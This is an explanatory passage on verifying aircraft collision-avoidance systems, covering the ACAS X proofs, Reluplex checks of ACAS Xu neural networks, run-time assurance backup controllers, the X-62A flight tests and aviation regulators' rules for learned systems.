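L describes the states in which the current advice will keep the aircraft apart for the rest of the encounter without further advice. The theorem applies when the encounter starts in such a state and some simple initial conditions (init) hold. The loop can then run any number of times. In each pass, the system either issues new advice that satisfies L or keeps the old advice (skip), the pilot accelerates accordingly, and the aircraft move. Under the theorem, the aircraft never collide (nocol).

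Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other at the same height, and one is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. It must gain 100 feet before the other aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally. If it accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, this takes about 5.6 seconds. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to react, the total is 10.6 seconds, so the advice satisfies L only if at least 10.6 seconds remain. If the pilot takes 8 seconds to react, the same advice given with 11 seconds left comes too late.

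The pilot also has to follow the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's advice to climb.

The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which computes a safe region automatically. The original proof simplifies the encounter to a two-dimensional side view and assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and direction. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes that assumption by treating the other aircraft as an opponent in a game.

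Jeannin and colleagues, who published the original proof in 2015, also compared it with the advice in a development version of ACAS X. They found counterexamples, states in which the advice did not satisfy their safety condition. A counterexample does not always lead to a crash, because later advice may still prevent one, and a further version of the theorem allows for this. The counterexamples showed the developers exactly which table entries to examine.

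### Checking a neural network

The table for ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, took up more than two gigabytes in an early prototype, too much for some aircraft computers. Its developers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. The networks were trained to imitate the table, not by reinforcement learning. Each network scores five options (clear of conflict, and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system advises the option with the lowest score.

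A network may imitate the table well on average and still give bad advice at some point between the examples it learned from. In 2017, Katz and colleagues built a program called Reluplex to look for such points. One property they checked was that the network must never rate "clear of conflict" as the best option when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

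Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property. Each unit in the network outputs the larger of zero and its input, so its output follows one of two straight lines. Once every unit's line is fixed, the network becomes a set of linear equations that Reluplex can solve. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of lines, too many to try one by one, so Reluplex leaves the choice of line open at first and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. If it rules out every case, the property holds for every input in the range.

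Katz and colleagues proved many of the properties they checked, found inputs that broke others, and ran out of time on some.

### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

A property like the one above covers the network's advice at a single moment. Suppose the network advises a strong left turn, then a strong right turn a second later, and keeps alternating. It never outputs "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the property, but the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder. To rule this out, a proof has to combine the network with a model of how the aircraft move and follow the cycle of advice and motion until the encounter ends.

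In 2022, Bak and Tran checked whether encounters could end in a collision under the ACAS Xu prototype, working backwards from collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly and an intruder that flew straight. Even so, they found encounters in which the networks steered the aircraft into a collision. Their paper's title calls the early prototype "unsafe", but the finding does not apply to the official table.

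In 2024, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer combined the two kinds of proof. A theorem about motion shows that the aircraft never collide if all the advice satisfies a condition like L. A program then checks whether the network's advice satisfies that condition in every state. If it does, the aircraft stay safe however long the encounter lasts. For networks that gave climb and descend advice, the researchers proved some scenarios safe and listed the regions where the advice failed in others. The result still depends on the motion model, including its assumptions about pilots.

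### An escape at every step

A backup controller makes it unnecessary to verify a whole network in advance. As in Krasowski's reachability analysis for cars, the computer checks only the next action and repeats the check as the aircraft flies:

1. Predict the state that the learned action would lead to.
2. From that state, simulate a fixed escape manoeuvre until the aircraft reaches a condition it can safely maintain.
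3. If the escape works, carry out the learned action. Otherwise, start the escape now.

The escape in the third step is available because the previous check confirmed it. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance.

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres per second, 30 degrees below the horizontal, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. To escape, it must roll level, which takes one second, and then pull up at five times the force of gravity. It loses 100 metres during the roll and about 137 during the pull-up, so the escape needs about 237 metres. Twice a second, the computer checks whether the aircraft could still escape after another half-second of diving. At 300 metres above the ground, it would have 250 metres left, which is enough, so the dive continues. At 250 metres, it would have only 200 left, so the escape begins and the aircraft levels out about 13 metres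 above the ground. A real system would need a margin for errors in the terrain map and in the aircraft's measured height.

### A backup for a team

With several agents, one agent's escape maneuver can endanger another. In *MAMPS*, Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019) give a method for a team with a central controller and prove that it is safe. Their examples are simulated ground robots, which escape by braking as hard as they can and staying still.

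Suppose three robots, A, B and C, are driving in a line, and A is about to hit an obstacle. MAMPS first simulates one step in which all three follow their learned policies, then simulates all three braking. A would not stop in time, so A must brake now. MAMPS repeats the check with A braking, and B would run into A, so B must brake too. On the third check, C can continue and still stop safely later, so MAMPS makes A and B brake and lets C continue. If MAMPS finds no safe combination, all the robots brake.

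The proof uses the same induction as for a shield, applied to recoverable states. A state is recoverable if all the robots could brake to a stop from it without a collision. If every robot brakes for one step from a recoverable state, the next state is also recoverable, so MAMPS always has at least one combination of actions that keeps the team recoverable. The guarantee holds for any learned policy, but the robots must start in a recoverable state, and the model must predict their motion exactly, with no random events.

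The learned policies came from multi-agent reinforcement learning with a collision penalty. With four robots and four obstacles, they kept a robot safe for a whole episode less than half the time. With MAMPS, every robot stayed safe in all 500 test episodes. Three-robot teams reached almost as many goals with MAMPS as without it, but four-robot teams reached far fewer because they braked more often. A simpler backup, which made the whole team brake whenever one robot had to, did much worse, often reaching only about a tenth as many goals.

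Aircraft cannot end an escape by stopping, but they could end it in separate holding circles at different heights. The simulated manoeuvres must reach those circles without a collision, and, as with Choi and colleagues' air taxis, avoiding one neighbour may mean turning towards another. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) gives a formation of aircraft a shared escape. A leader follows a path that engineers have checked in advance, and the others can fall back on the same path. The method has a safety proof and avoided all collisions in 100 simulated trials in a city. It does not use learned policies, and its proof does not cover traffic without a common leader.

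### Backup controllers in flight

The best evidence from daily use comes from automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path over a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns. The system supervises human pilots and contains no learned policy. Its designers put avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot ahead of preventing collisions, so it acts as late as it can.

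*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that blends the pilot's commands with the escape commands instead of switching abruptly between them. The system continually simulates an escape and measures how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit. The pilot has full control when that margin is large. When it is smaller, the system uses a weighted average of the two commands. If the pilot commands 10 degrees nose-down, the escape commands 20 degrees nose-up and the weights are equal, the result is 5 degrees nose-up.

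Singletary and colleagues tested their system on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can fly under experimental software. In 14 tests over five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, acceleration and permitted airspace, and the system enforced every limit. They designed it to supervise AI as well, but in these flights it supervised only a human pilot.

In a separate programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, machine-learning agents flew the same aircraft, the X-62A, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The programme included mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, and DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. Each agent controlled one aircraft, so the flights are not evidence about jointly trained teams.

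The safety pilots were the backup controller, and they had little time to act. DARPA described nose-to-nose passes at 1,200 miles per hour, a closing speed at which two aircraft 2,000 feet apart meet in just over a second. A pilot would have to recognise the danger before then. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed the safety pilots, the long-run share of flights that need them could still be up to 13 per cent.

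### Rules for systems that learn

European and American regulators both distinguish systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in March 2024 on machine learning for systems that assist or work with people. The guidance covers networks trained in advance on data and leaves reinforcement learning and learning in service for later. In November 2025, the agency proposed its first formal guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation.

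The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It recommends starting with low-risk uses and building up experience. Neither regulator bans reinforcement learning, but as of late 2025 neither had published a complete method for certifying a policy trained with it, even one that stays fixed in service.

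Run-time assurance may be the easier route to approval. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers its use for aircraft functions too complex to verify by ordinary methods. Engineers instead verify a monitor and a backup controller, which keep the complex function within safe limits. A frozen learned policy fits this arrangement well.

A policy that keeps learning in service is harder to approve because certification applies to a fixed design, and each update creates a new one. A verified backup could still limit what each version does, as long as the backup's model of the surrounding traffic stays valid. But in a fleet that learns together, each aircraft's updates change the traffic around the others.
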